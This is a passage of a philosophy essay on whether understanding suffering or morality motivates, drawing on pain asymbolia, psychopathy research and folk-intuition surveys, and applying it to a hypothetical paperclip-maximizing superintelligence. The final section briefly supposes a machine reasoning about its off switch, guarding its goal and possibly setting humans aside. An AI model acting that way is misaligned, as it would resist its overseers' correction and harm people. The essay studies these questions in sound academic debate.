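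If Pearce says that patients with asymbolia don't feel *real* agony, it isn't fair to accuse him of a no true Scotsman move as long as he has some reason besides their indifference. He does have one, because the patients themselves say that the pain is nothing much. To refute him, we would need a patient who said that her pain was as horrible as any she had ever felt and that she had no wish at all for it to stop. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Pain Isn't Painful* considers whether asymbolia might be like this, with the brain damage removing the ordinary desire not to have unpleasant experiences, but objects that the patients don't talk that way. If such a patient did turn up, and Pearce answered that she couldn't be in agony because she didn't want it to stop, he would be making his claim true by definition.

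### How much the cases can support

All of this is based on very few people. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30. Bain calls his conclusions tentative because the detailed case studies are old and report exceptions.

Griffith and Kind go further and argue that philosophers shouldn't assume that these patients feel pain at all. Schilder and Stengel pricked one woman's hand and asked her whether it hurt, which was a leading question. She said it did, but that she didn't know what it really was, and that maybe her heart hurt. Many of the patients also had trouble understanding or producing speech, so it's risky to rely on their choice of words. Other patients denied being in pain. In a 1948 study, two patients said repeatedly that a pin didn't hurt, even when it drew blood. Griffith and Kind think it is more accurate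 to say that the patients undergo harmful stimulation without suffering than that they feel pain without suffering.

Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, find these reasons weak. Some of the patients had no trouble with speech and still described their experiences as pain. Anyone whose pain had changed so much might be unsure what to call it, and patients who never reported any pain may have had a different condition. People on morphine give similar reports. They often say for a while that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. These replies seem good enough to keep the question open, though reports from emergency room patients on morphine aren't much more reliable than reports from patients who have just had a stroke.

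It is also unclear which kind of brain damage is responsible. Berthier's patients all had damage around the insula, a region deep inside the brain. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who still responded emotionally to pain after losing much of the insula on both sides, along with other regions that researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain. The same paper says that no study had replicated Berthier's finding. This makes the usual neurological explanation less certain, but it doesn't change what Berthier's patients said and did.

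### Whose pain it seems to be

Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, explains asymbolia differently. To keep the body going, the brain has to coordinate many processes, from releasing natural painkillers to deciding whether to see a doctor. Gerrans thinks it does this by modeling a single self that is damaged, has to act, and will feel the consequences. Pain normally distresses people because their brains process it as something that matters to them. If brain damage disrupts the part of this model that deals with the body, they may still notice pain without being distressed by it.

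Gerrans compares asymbolia to depersonalization, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves. One person with depersonalization said that pain in their own body felt "as if it were somebody else's pain".

If Gerrans is right, whether a pain bothers someone depends partly on whether her brain treats it as hers. That counts against Atiq's argument that nothing in the way an aversion feels marks it as one person's rather than another's. A machine could then experience its victims' pain with detachment, as a person can experience her own pain when her brain doesn't treat it as hers. Pearce can reply that a perfect mirror-touch synesthete would experience other people's pain as her own, without detachment. But then knowing what the pain is like isn't enough to move her. Her brain also has to treat the pain as hers, and a machine's designer might leave that step out.

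"Minding" pain may involve more than one reaction. Surgeons used to perform lobotomies as a last resort for chronic pain. Afterwards, patients said the pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them. Gerrans notes that they still flinched from new injuries, often more than before, whereas patients with asymbolia don't flinch. Bain suggests that a lobotomy removes anxiety about pain without making the pain less unpleasant. If so, these patients still have some motivation to avoid pain, and they aren't a counterexample to Pearce.

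### Wanting and liking

The evidence that feelings and motives can occur without each other is better for pleasure than for pain. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues judged rats' pleasure by their facial expressions, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain parts of the brain stopped eating and would have starved without help. But when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats did. In other experiments, electrical stimulation of the brain made rats eat more, but they showed no more signs of enjoying the food. Berridge concluded that "liking" and "wanting" depend on different systems in the brain.

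Rats can't report what they feel when they taste sugar, so the experiments show only that the usual signs of pleasure can occur without any effort to get more sugar. Still, this is roughly what we would expect if a creature could know what pleasure is like without pursuing it.

Agony may differ from pleasure in this respect. People often stop eating a meal they enjoy without any struggle, but the pain of a kidney stone is very hard to ignore. Evidence that agony can occur without the urge to escape it would be an animal that showed every sign of severe pain but didn't try to escape, although it could and had not learned that trying was useless. Patients with asymbolia don't fit this description, because they neither show the usual signs of distress nor try to escape.

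### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are born unable to feel physical pain, because the nerve fibers that normally carry pain signals don't work. They may still mind very much when other people are in pain. Patients with asymbolia, by contrast, may feel pain but don't mind it.

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested how well such people judge others' pain. The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) describes the procedure. The twelve patients showed no discomfort when the researchers pricked and pinched them, pressed hard on their limbs and faces, and exposed them to temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. The patients and a larger control group then rated, from 1 to 10, how much various events would hurt, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. They watched clips of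 accidents, including a gymnast falling from a bar and a boxer badly straining an ankle, with the injured person's face hidden and no cries audible. They also judged pain from faces and filled in a questionnaire about how readily they share other people's feelings.

| Task | Patients compared with controls |
|---|---|
| Rating painful events described in words | No difference |
| Judging pain from facial expressions | Very similar |
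| Rating accidents in clips without faces or cries | Lower and more variable ratings, and weaker emotional reactions |
| Questionnaire on emotional empathy | No difference |

The patients therefore knew a lot about pain. They had presumably learned from other people that drilling a tooth hurts more than a mosquito bite, much as blind people learn that tomatoes are red. They did worse when they had to work out from the accident alone how much it would hurt. In these people, at least, lacking experiential understanding made predictive understanding worse. Yudkowsky would expect a good enough model of the nervous system to compensate for this lack, and the results give no evidence against this.

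Among the patients, those with higher empathy scores gave higher ratings of other people's pain, but this wasn't true of the controls. It looks as though people who can't draw on memories of pain have to make an effort to appreciate someone else's, and those who care more make more effort. That gives some support to Murdoch's idea that a person may have to care in order to see clearly. But the study had only twelve patients, and a correlation doesn't show that caring came first. A patient who was better at recognizing pain might become more sympathetic as a result.

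Danziger and two other colleagues later scanned the brains of thirteen patients and thirteen controls while they looked at images of injuries and of faces in pain. Jarrett (2009) explains in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that many researchers thought people understand another person's pain by simulating it with their own pain circuits. If so, the patients should have responded differently from the controls. But both groups showed activity in the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which researchers had associated with pain. Danziger's team suggested that these areas were responding to how emotionally disturbing the images were.

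However, stronger activity in these areas was correlated with greater physical arousal in the controls but not in the patients. In the patients alone, higher empathy scores were correlated with more activity in regions that people use to take another person's perspective.

The scans don't show that the patients were feeling pain. Cocks's *Hard to ignore* quotes a later study that applied pressure that would normally be painful to people with the same condition. They felt no pain, even though the brain areas that usually respond to it were as active as in anyone else. We therefore can't tell from activity in these areas whether someone knows what pain is like.

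Not everyone with the condition finds empathy easy. In an interview in Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a man called Paul, who has never felt pain, says it is "hard understanding pain when you don't feel it yourself," and he has trouble showing empathy to people in pain. Paul might care more if he could feel what they feel, as Pearce would predict. But Danziger's patients scored as high on emotional empathy as the controls did, so feeling pain isn't necessary for caring about it.

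Pearce could point out that these patients have suffered in other ways. Jarrett suggests that they may use their experience of grief or rejection to understand physical pain. The commenter who separated the two questions had raised a similar possibility, that a mind might accurately model one kind of experience through another. If the patients do this, they have some experiential understanding of suffering, though not of pain. Someone who had never suffered at all would be a better test, but no such person is available.

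### A sufferer inside the maximizer

Unlike Danziger's patients, who learn about pain from the outside, the maximizer might be able to run a model of a victim so detailed that the model itself was in pain. In the 2013 discussion, one commenter argued that the maximizer would then be in pain too, because part of it would be. After all, only part of a human brain produces pain, and we still say the whole person is in pain.

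Yudkowsky replied that a model can give the right answers without going through the same steps as the thing it models. His example was an arithmetic procedure that repeatedly rewrites a number. The numbers can become enormous, but the mathematician Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that they always eventually reach zero, so a program that just prints 0 gives the same final answer as one that carries out every step. Similarly, the maximizer might predict a scream using a shortcut that involved nothing like pain. But he thought some of its models probably would suffer, because the maximizer had no reason to avoid making models that did.

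Even if they do, the maximizer doesn't necessarily know what suffering is like just because the suffering happens inside it. If a fetus can feel pain late in pregnancy, its mother may not know when it does. When a woman has a toothache, by contrast, the part of her brain that produces the pain affects the rest of her, so she can describe the pain, compare it with last week's, and decide to ring the dentist. A model that only supplies the maximizer with predictions doesn't affect it in these ways.

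The model is still connected to the maximizer in some way, because it supplies predictions, and the maximizer can read off everything the model would say about its pain. A hospital manager can likewise read every patient's pain score from the charts. But even if her records are perfect, she can't learn from them what agony is like if she has never felt anything similar. The commenter who separated the two questions asked whether a larger mind would have to become conscious itself to make use of its conscious parts. If it wouldn't, the maximizer could contain minds in pain and, like the manager, have complete records of that pain without knowing what it is like.

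Shminux thought that any sensible designer of a paperclip maximizer would isolate its models of people from the part that pursues the goal. Shminux was also willing to grant Pearce that an isolated model wouldn't give the maximizer a first-person perspective on their pain. On that view, the maximizer contains people who suffer but lacks experiential understanding of suffering, and this doesn't make its forecasts worse.

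Suppose the maximizer could remove the barrier and feel a victim's agony as its own. Pearce would say that this is the knowledge it was missing. If agony always moves the one who feels it, the maximizer would have some motivation to make the agony stop, though it could do so by putting the barrier back instead of sparing the victim. But it would have no reason to remove the barrier, because it already has the forecasts it needs and feeling agony might lead it to make fewer paperclips.

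## People who seem to know right from wrong and not care

Unlike Danziger's patients, who couldn't feel pain but cared about other people's, psychopaths can feel pain but seem not to be bothered by other people's suffering. Brink only had to imagine an amoralist, but if some psychopaths sincerely judge that their crimes are wrong and are not moved at all by that judgement, then amoralists actually exist and strict internalism is false.

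Researchers usually measure psychopathy with the revised Psychopathy Checklist, which a clinician fills in from interviews and official records. People score points for callousness, impulsiveness, a lack of remorse and a criminal history, among other things. From a high score, researchers can infer that someone has behaved badly and doesn't seem sorry, but not whether he knows he did wrong. To find that out, they need a test that doesn't count indifference as a wrong answer.

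### The moral/conventional task

Psychologists had already designed a test of this kind for children. In the *moral/conventional task*, an experimenter describes bad behavior, such as a child hitting a classmate or talking during a lesson. The experimenter asks whether it was all right, how serious it was and, if it was wrong, why. The most important question is whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it.

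As Levy (2013) explains in *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting and pulling hair are wrong even with permission. People also usually consider moral offenses more serious than breaches of convention, and explain why moral offenses are wrong by mentioning the harm to the victim.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the psychopaths as psychiatric hospital patients in the legal category of "Psychopathic Disorder". Unlike the other offenders, the psychopaths mostly did not distinguish moral from conventional offenses, and they mentioned victims' welfare less often when explaining why something was wrong.

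Blair traced this to a lack of empathy. Most children are upset when they make someone cry, so they learn that hitting is wrong for a different reason than talking in class is. A child who isn't upset may learn only that adults forbid both. If Blair is right, this would support the view that psychopaths lack some understanding, and the evidence for it would not depend on how they behave.

However, the psychopaths made the opposite mistake from the one this explanation predicts. If they thought hitting was only against the rules, they should have said that it was fine with the teacher's permission. Instead, they tended to say that even the conventional offenses would be unacceptable with permission. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed in the hope of being released sooner. Levy points out that the same answers could mean that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one. And if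 they were trying to impress the staff, their answers are poor evidence of which distinctions they could draw.

Levy also doubts that the task measures moral understanding in general. Pinching someone harms a victim, but it is probably less serious than parking across the entrance to a freeway at rush hour. Boxers can permit each other to punch. Some religious believers have moral concepts but think all moral rules depend on God's authority. Failing the task is better evidence about whether someone sees other people's distress as a reason in its own right than about whether they understand morality in general.

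### Tests with less to gain from lying

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that appearing strict would not help. They told 109 prisoners with varying levels of psychopathy that exactly half the offenses on a list would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, and asked them to say which ones. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

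Levy thinks this experiment changed more than the incentive to lie. The prisoners had to say what *normal* people would consider wrong, which an outsider can learn. An anthropologist may know exactly which foods an island's people consider taboo without thinking it wrong to eat them. Knowing how many offenses belonged in each group also helped the prisoners. According to Levy, intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, as we would expect if they were working out a pattern in how others talk. Although the total psychopathy score made no difference, prisoners who scored higher on its emotional component did worse.

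Levy concludes that psychopaths may know the rules without believing them. This resembles Hare's suggestion that some people use moral words in inverted commas, but Levy doesn't infer his conclusion from psychopaths' lack of motivation. He predicts that they would deny that some moral rules apply to them if they were asked in the right way and had nothing to gain by lying. This prediction could turn out to be false, so he isn't protecting a claim by redefining "moral knowledge".

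*Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a later experiment in which American online workers with different levels of psychopathy judged moral dilemmas. Some said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy affects both judgements. If so, more psychopathic people differ somewhat from others in what they think society's standards are, as well as in whether they accept them.

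In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) tested 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric center, along with 35 men with no criminal convictions. The men considered 21 dilemmas in which harming one person would bring some benefit, usually to others. The harm was indirect in the *impersonal* dilemmas, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one, and direct in the *personal* ones, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

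All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The psychopaths also scored about as well as the others on a questionnaire about the importance of things like keeping promises and not stealing, averaging 276, compared with 286 for the men without convictions and 290 for the other offenders. Yet their cortisol, a stress hormone, didn't rise significantly during a stressful test, while the other groups' did. The researchers inferred that people can make these judgements without normal emotional responses.

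The evidence is weaker than the title's claim. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In 11 of the dilemmas, a personal harm would benefit other people. The psychopaths accepted the harm more often than the other groups in eight of these, though not by a statistically significant margin. Another weakness is that participants answered "Would you do it?", which is about what they would choose rather than what they think is right. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a 2013 study of 102 students, psychopathic traits predicted what people said they would do, but not what they judged acceptable.

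Even a clear result would have shown only that psychopaths weigh unusual harms much as other people do, not whether they understand what is wrong with an ordinary cruel act. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without any emotional response to a victim. Participants were therefore asked separately about hurting people and about causing them distress, and psychopathy affected their judgements about causing fear. Levy mentions a related pattern, in which people high in psychopathy score lower than others on moral concerns about harm and fairness, but at or near normal levels on concerns about authority, loyalty and purity.

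In 2018 Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld combined many such studies in a meta-analysis and found only a small relationship between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. That average could hide larger relationships in opposite directions, because total scores combine several traits. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found in 2021 that four components of psychopathy had contrasting relationships with people's decisions in moral dilemmas. But the meta-analysis makes it hard to maintain that psychopaths in general can't tell right from wrong. They seem mostly to know which acts are wrong. There is a better case that they don't fully understand *why* some of those acts are wrong, when the reason is that somebody suffers.

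None of this shows that any psychopath is an amoralist. A man who commits a robbery may have felt some reluctance that greed or anger outweighed. Most of these studies measured judgements and didn't check for such weak motives.

### Empathy on request

Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) asked whether psychopaths can't respond to other people's pain or just usually don't. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched short films of two hands. In each film, one hand caressed, hit or pushed away the other. The researchers later did similar things to the participants' own hands to find out which parts of each man's brain were active when he experienced them himself.

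When the men simply watched the films, these areas were less active in the psychopaths than in the others. The researchers then told everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, and the difference became much smaller. They concluded that psychopaths can respond to other people's experiences in a relatively normal way when they try, but do so less spontaneously.

This counts against Pearce's comparison between psychopaths and people who can't echolocate, because nobody can start to echolocate when a researcher asks them to. If the scans measured empathy, psychopaths are more like people who rarely listen than people who are deaf. Murdoch might have called this a failure of attention, and it would explain how a man can manipulate his victims skillfully without being troubled by their feelings.

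But the scans can't show that the psychopaths felt anything like pain, because people who have never felt pain show normal activity in the brain areas that usually respond to it. A psychopath who deliberately empathizes with a victim might learn how much a blow hurts and still not want to help. The study didn't test whether he would want to help, which is what Pearce most needs to know.

### Patients who lost their concern

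Some people become callous after an injury to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a part of the brain behind the forehead and above the eyes. Neurologists call this "acquired sociopathy". These people are in some ways better test cases than psychopaths, because they grew up with ordinary feelings and had every chance to learn right from wrong.

The best-known patient is a man whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot. He had been a successful husband and businessman until surgeons removed a brain tumor. Afterwards he was still intelligent and could solve imaginary moral and social problems as well as anyone, but he lost his job, his savings and his marriage. Most people sweat slightly when they see disturbing pictures, but patients like Elliot tend not to.

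The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that such patients are counterexamples to internalism. They use moral words correctly and reason normally about what people ought to do, so we have as much reason to attribute moral beliefs to them as to anyone else. But their behavior and missing sweat response suggest that those beliefs don't motivate them. We can't easily say that they have lost their moral concepts, because the injury seems to have left their other knowledge intact.

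Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that internalism is about the judgements people make in real situations about what they themselves ought to do. The tests mostly concern imaginary situations. Elliot once listed many sensible ways to deal with a problem and then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. Perhaps he never reached the kind of conclusion that moves people. His trouble also extended far beyond morality, since he ruined himself as well as disappointing others. A general inability to make decisions isn't moral indifference.

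Damage to this region may also change people's moral judgements. Cima and colleagues discuss an experiment in which patients with such damage judged impersonal harms much as other people do, but were more willing to push the man off the bridge. The change is limited, since their judgements were normal in most of the dilemmas, but it means Roskies can't treat their moral thinking as fully intact.

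Even if she is right about the patients, they are counterexamples only to strict internalism. Conditional internalists can exempt a man who can't organize his own life. The exemption is plausible in this case because doctors can identify the injury without first checking whether the patient cares about morality.

The age at which the damage happens matters. In 1999 Damasio and colleagues described two adults who had injured this part of the brain before they were sixteen months old. They behaved even worse than patients like Elliot, and unlike him they also reasoned poorly about moral and social problems. Two cases can't establish much, but they fit the idea that people need certain feelings to acquire moral understanding and can keep much of it after losing those feelings. If so, a psychopath who never had the feelings may understand less than Elliot, though both seem indifferent.

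### Kumar's way out of the circle

An internalist could accept all these results and still deny that anyone has found an amoralist. Suppose a psychopath passes every possible test of moral understanding and remains unmoved. An externalist will say that he makes moral judgements and doesn't care about them, but an internalist can answer that if he really made moral judgements, they would move him. Using evidence about psychopaths to refute internalism therefore seems to beg the question, because the argument works only if we already assume that people can make moral judgements without being moved.

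The philosopher Victor Kumar proposed a solution in *Psychopathy and Internalism* (2016). He treats moral judgement as a *natural kind*, a category that scientists discover rather than simply define, such as gold. People once identified gold by its color and weight. Chemists later found out what the clear examples had in common, so they could say that iron pyrite isn't gold, even though it looks like it, without deciding in advance what pyrite was.

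Kumar thinks we can investigate moral judgement in the same way. We start with clear cases, find which features occur together in them and help explain how people think and act, and then see how many of those features psychopaths' judgements have. Drawing on research with the moral/conventional task, he argues that people who judge something morally wrong treat it as serious, wrong in other places too, wrong whatever authorities say, and wrong whatever anyone thinks. Motivation isn't one of these features, so his account doesn't settle the dispute by definition.

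By this standard, Kumar concludes, psychopaths have an *impaired* capacity for moral judgement, neither fully present nor fully absent. Similarly, it would be misleading to say either that a man who confuses red with green can see colors or that he can't, and an optician would ask which ones he mixes up. If Kumar is right, psychopaths are not the clear counterexample that externalists wanted. But he thinks they still pose a problem for internalists, because internalism can't explain why psychopaths have these particular difficulties with moral judgement.

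This is better than arguing over definitions, but the answer depends on how psychopaths do on the moral/conventional task, and the evidence from Blair's ten patients looks weaker now than it did in 1995. If psychopaths can draw the distinction themselves, their capacity is less impaired than Kumar thought, and the externalist's case is stronger. If Levy is right that they only track how others draw it, the impairment may be worse.

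The maximizer would pass the task easily. It could identify which acts people consider serious, which they condemn in every country, and which they would condemn even if a teacher allowed them. But we still wouldn't know whether the maximizer itself regarded any act as wrong, so Levy's question about the prisoners would come up again. Kumar's approach also starts from features that go together in human beings but may not in a machine that learned about morality in some other way.

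### What ordinary people say about the unmoved

Internalists who say that an unmoved person doesn't *really* think an act is wrong often claim to be describing how everyone uses these words. The philosopher Shaun Nichols tested this with a story about John, a psychopathic criminal who has hurt and killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nichols asked 26 students whether John really understands that it is wrong, and 85% said yes.

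Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated the survey word for word with 93 online participants, and only 48% said yes. Among 40 American college students, 50% did. The researchers also saw problems with the story, since John might be slightly reluctant to kill, and people may want to say that a murderer understands what he is doing so that they can blame him.

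They therefore wrote a milder story. Anna is buying a phone, and the cashier shows her two identical ones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. Anna thinks that not choosing it would be a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong", but she has no desire at all to choose it and tells the cashier that she doesn't care which she gets. She has nothing to gain from the other phone, so no selfish motive could be outweighing a weak moral one.

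The researchers varied the explanation of Anna's behavior from version to version. They asked some participants whether Anna *understands* that it is wrong not to choose the charitable phone, and others whether she *believes* it. Between 33 and 88 people answered each question about each version below.

| What the story says about Anna | She understands it is wrong (% yes) | She believes it is wrong (% yes) |
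|---|---|---|
| She feels torn, but prefers the other phone's color | 85 | 80 |
| A personal crisis has left her listless | 81 | 70 |
| She lacks compassion and empathy | 76 | 46 |
| She calls things "wrong" only because others do | 51 | 45 |
| No explanation | 55 | 36 |

Björnsson and colleagues suggest that people assume a moral judgement will motivate whoever makes it, unless something explains why it hasn't. A personal crisis is a good explanation, so most people think the listless Anna still believes that her choice is wrong. When no explanation is given, most people think she doesn't believe it's wrong. This fits conditional internalism quite well, although some of the differences, such as the one between 46% and 36%, were too small to establish with these samples.

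The researchers go further and suggest that a substantial majority of people are internalists about moral belief, even though 46% said that the Anna without empathy believes her choice is wrong. They point out that almost as many said the same of the Anna who only copies other people's use of "wrong", and that hardly any philosopher would count that as a real moral judgement. So some people who say "she believes it" may mean very little by it. But similar percentages don't show that people had the same reason for both answers, and some of the 46% may just be externalists.

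In the earlier survey by Strandberg and Björklund, who also worked on this one, most people said that even a mentally healthy Anna *could* think she was required to give. The results may differ because the earlier question was about what Anna could believe, while the later one was about what she actually believes. Internalism is a claim about what is possible, so an externalist can still answer no to the later question. A person's complete lack of interest is often good evidence that she doesn't mean what she says. Björnsson and colleagues tried to rule out insincerity by describing Anna's thoughts, but readers may still have doubted her.

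Strandberg and Björklund's results also depended partly on education. About half of the participants who had studied some philosophy said that a psychopath could think she was required to give, compared with about a third of the others. Studying philosophy made no difference to answers about depression or apathy. Strandberg and Björklund suspect that people without philosophical training doubt that psychopaths can make moral judgements because psychopaths lack empathy, not because they lack motivation. In a supplementary survey, 81% thought that a whole society could classify acts as morally required, and really think they were, without anyone ever being motivated to do them. This result counts against communal internalism and suggests that few people share Lenman's sense that his planet of indifferent moral scientists is preposterous.

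The gap between "understands" and "believes" was largest for the Anna without empathy. It doesn't seem to come from a wish to blame her, since 58% said she understood that it was wrong when she shot a hiker to test her rifle, and 62% said so when she shot a motorcycle. The researchers' best guess is that believing something involves endorsing it, while understanding it doesn't. If so, the claim that a psychopath doesn't *understand* that his crimes are wrong is harder to defend than the claim that he doesn't believe it. It would sound more natural to say that he understands it but doesn't believe it. Levy would agree that psychopaths don't believe their crimes are wrong, but he thinks they also fail to understand wrongness when it depends on causing distress.

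## Whether greater intelligence brings better aims

Someone who understands the claim that an act is wrong, but doesn't believe it, might come to believe it by thinking longer. People sometimes change their aims this way. A hunter may give up hunting after reading about animal minds, although nobody has threatened or bribed him. If clear thinking can improve a person's aims, we might expect a machine that thinks far better than any person to end up with far better aims.

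### Reconsidering a goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, rely on this idea when they argue that people who fear paperclip maximizers use "intelligence" in two senses. They point out that a human brought up to value only paperclips could still reflect on that aim and give it up. In their view, general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. An adult playing chess with a small child may realize that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. A chess program can't do this because it has no information about the world beyond the board.

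A machine that considers only moves on the board is also harmless. To become dangerous, it has to realize things about the wider world, such as that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A dangerous machine would have to think like the general. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could widen its view this far would stop before asking whether its goal was worth having, and suggest that any stopping point would be arbitrary.

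But their own example suggests a difference between rethinking the means to a goal and rethinking the goal itself. The general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war. Her skill doesn't require her to ask whether the war is just, and a brilliant general may never ask. Likewise, a machine whose goal is to win at chess has a reason to think about its off switch, but usually has no reason to look for a better goal.

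Häggström considers four ways in which a superintelligence might fail to improve its goal. It might be unable to reflect on the goal, or able to but never do so. It might also reflect without revising the goal, or revise it without acting on the new one. Müller and Cannon reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goal, and thinks it might well do so from time to time. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goal it ended up with, since that is what having a goal means. But he doubts that it would revise its goal because, as Bostrom argues, it would judge any new goal by the one it already had.

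He describes an exception in which a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer replaces its goal with this better one, but only because it calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips.

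Dung adds that being able to revise a goal doesn't give anyone a motive to revise it, just as being able to learn Finnish doesn't make anyone want to. Since humans do revise their goals, Dung has to explain why machines might be different. One suggestion is that our true final goals are biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't very convincing, because a banker who leaves his job to nurse the dying isn't merely trying to get food and oxygen more effectively.

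Häggström has a better explanation. He says people don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. They try different ways of living until one suits them, and other people easily influence them. He thinks one of the closest human equivalents to the maximizer is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. On this view, people can reconsider their aims because those aims were never definite. A machine might do the same if its goal started out vague.

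### Goals that a machine has to work out

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that almost any goal starts out vague, even making paperclips. It is unclear whether staples count, or a paperclip twenty nanometers long, or one that snaps when used, or an ordinary one in a world with no paper left and nobody to use it. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its goal was.

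To learn, an agent needs a standard that tells it when it has gone wrong. If it is learning a final goal, that standard would seem to be its real goal, so it is hard to see how a final goal could be learned. Petersen answers that the standard can be *coherence*, meaning how well the agent's beliefs and aims fit together. Coherence is too formal to count as a goal, but it can rule goals out. For instance, an agent can't coherently aim to make paperclips from a substance that it believes doesn't exist.

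Coherence may not be enough to make an agent good. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible. Petersen therefore adds four claims about intelligent machines:

1. A coherent agent wants its future self to go on pursuing its goals.
2. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a separate machine that carries on its goals.
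3. The maximizer is itself carrying on the goals of the people who built it, so it should look to their purposes to find out what its own goal is.
4. Its builders' goals are connected to other people's in similar ways, so it should look for a goal that fits with everyone's.

People want paperclips to hold paper together, so a maximizer guided by its builders' purposes would aim for *useful* paperclips, a much less alarming goal. If it went on to reconcile everyone's goals, it would be doing what Petersen thinks ethical reasoning plausibly is. His argument resembles Pearce's comparison of other people with one's own future self, but it may work better for software, which can split into several copies.

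The weakest claim is that the maximizer should look to its builders' purposes. The maximizer has a reason to make its successors share its goals, because they will then make more of what it wants, but it has no such reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. People know that natural selection favored ancestors who had many children, and they still use contraception. A machine would consult its builders' purposes if it already wanted to do what they meant, but then the builders would already have given it a good aim.

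Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also accepts that the argument fails for any goal simple enough to specify completely. Perhaps a programmer could define a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size, and a machine could become superintelligent with the sole goal of making as many of those as possible. Petersen writes that "we would still be in serious trouble" in that case.

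In Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?*, the philosopher Tim Mulgan suggests a different way that agents might come to share values. Understanding the world helps an agent pursue any goal more efficiently, so every rational agent wants knowledge. A superintelligence that fully understood the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, which might change what it wanted. Mulgan argues that we can't rule this out until we understand the universe ourselves. He is right, but that isn't evidence that such a purpose exists, or that learning about it would change the goals of a machine that wanted only paperclips.

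Mulgan also warns that the discovery might be bad for us. Superintelligences might conclude that there is a God to whom humans are irrelevant, and a machine designed to be friendly might reluctantly set humans aside for some higher purpose. He thinks a machine can be reliably friendly only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals and experiences. But such a machine would also be a rational agent, so its values might converge on something inhuman. Trying to build friendly machines could therefore leave people worse off than not trying.

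Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a path can end almost anywhere. If moral knowledge exists and compels every sufficiently intelligent agent, all paths end at the same point. There could also be a limited number of end points, some much better for people than others. Designers would then have to find out which starting goals lead to the better ones.

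### Learning about the world and learning what matters

Petersen and Mulgan ask where a superintelligence's reasoning would lead, while Peter Railton asks how a mind becomes intelligent. Railton is a naturalist who takes moral facts to be part of the ordinary world. According to Dung, he hypothesizes that learning to respond to what matters ethically and learning to form accurate beliefs by responding to what matters for them depend on each other. A small child who learns to tell a playful scream from a frightened one learns a fact about other children, and perhaps also when to stop a game that frightens them. If machines learn in a similar way, it would be hard to remove their moral sensitivity without damaging their intelligence.

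Railton's hypothesis is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which agents are possible. But if Railton is right, superintelligences will usually have moral abilities, and agents like the paperclip maximizer will be rare. He supports the hypothesis partly with evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. That support is weaker than it once seemed, because psychopaths mostly appear to know which acts are wrong. Dung also objects that the hypothesis doesn't address whether a superintelligence would want to act on its moral abilities.

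Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a similar claim about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train these models to predict how human-written texts continue. Heylighen argues that the models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that they need both. Any plan could continue in more ways than a computer could check. People use their values to pick out what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks language models do the same with the values they have absorbed. If someone asked a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, he thinks it would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in human writing makes that a plausible next step.

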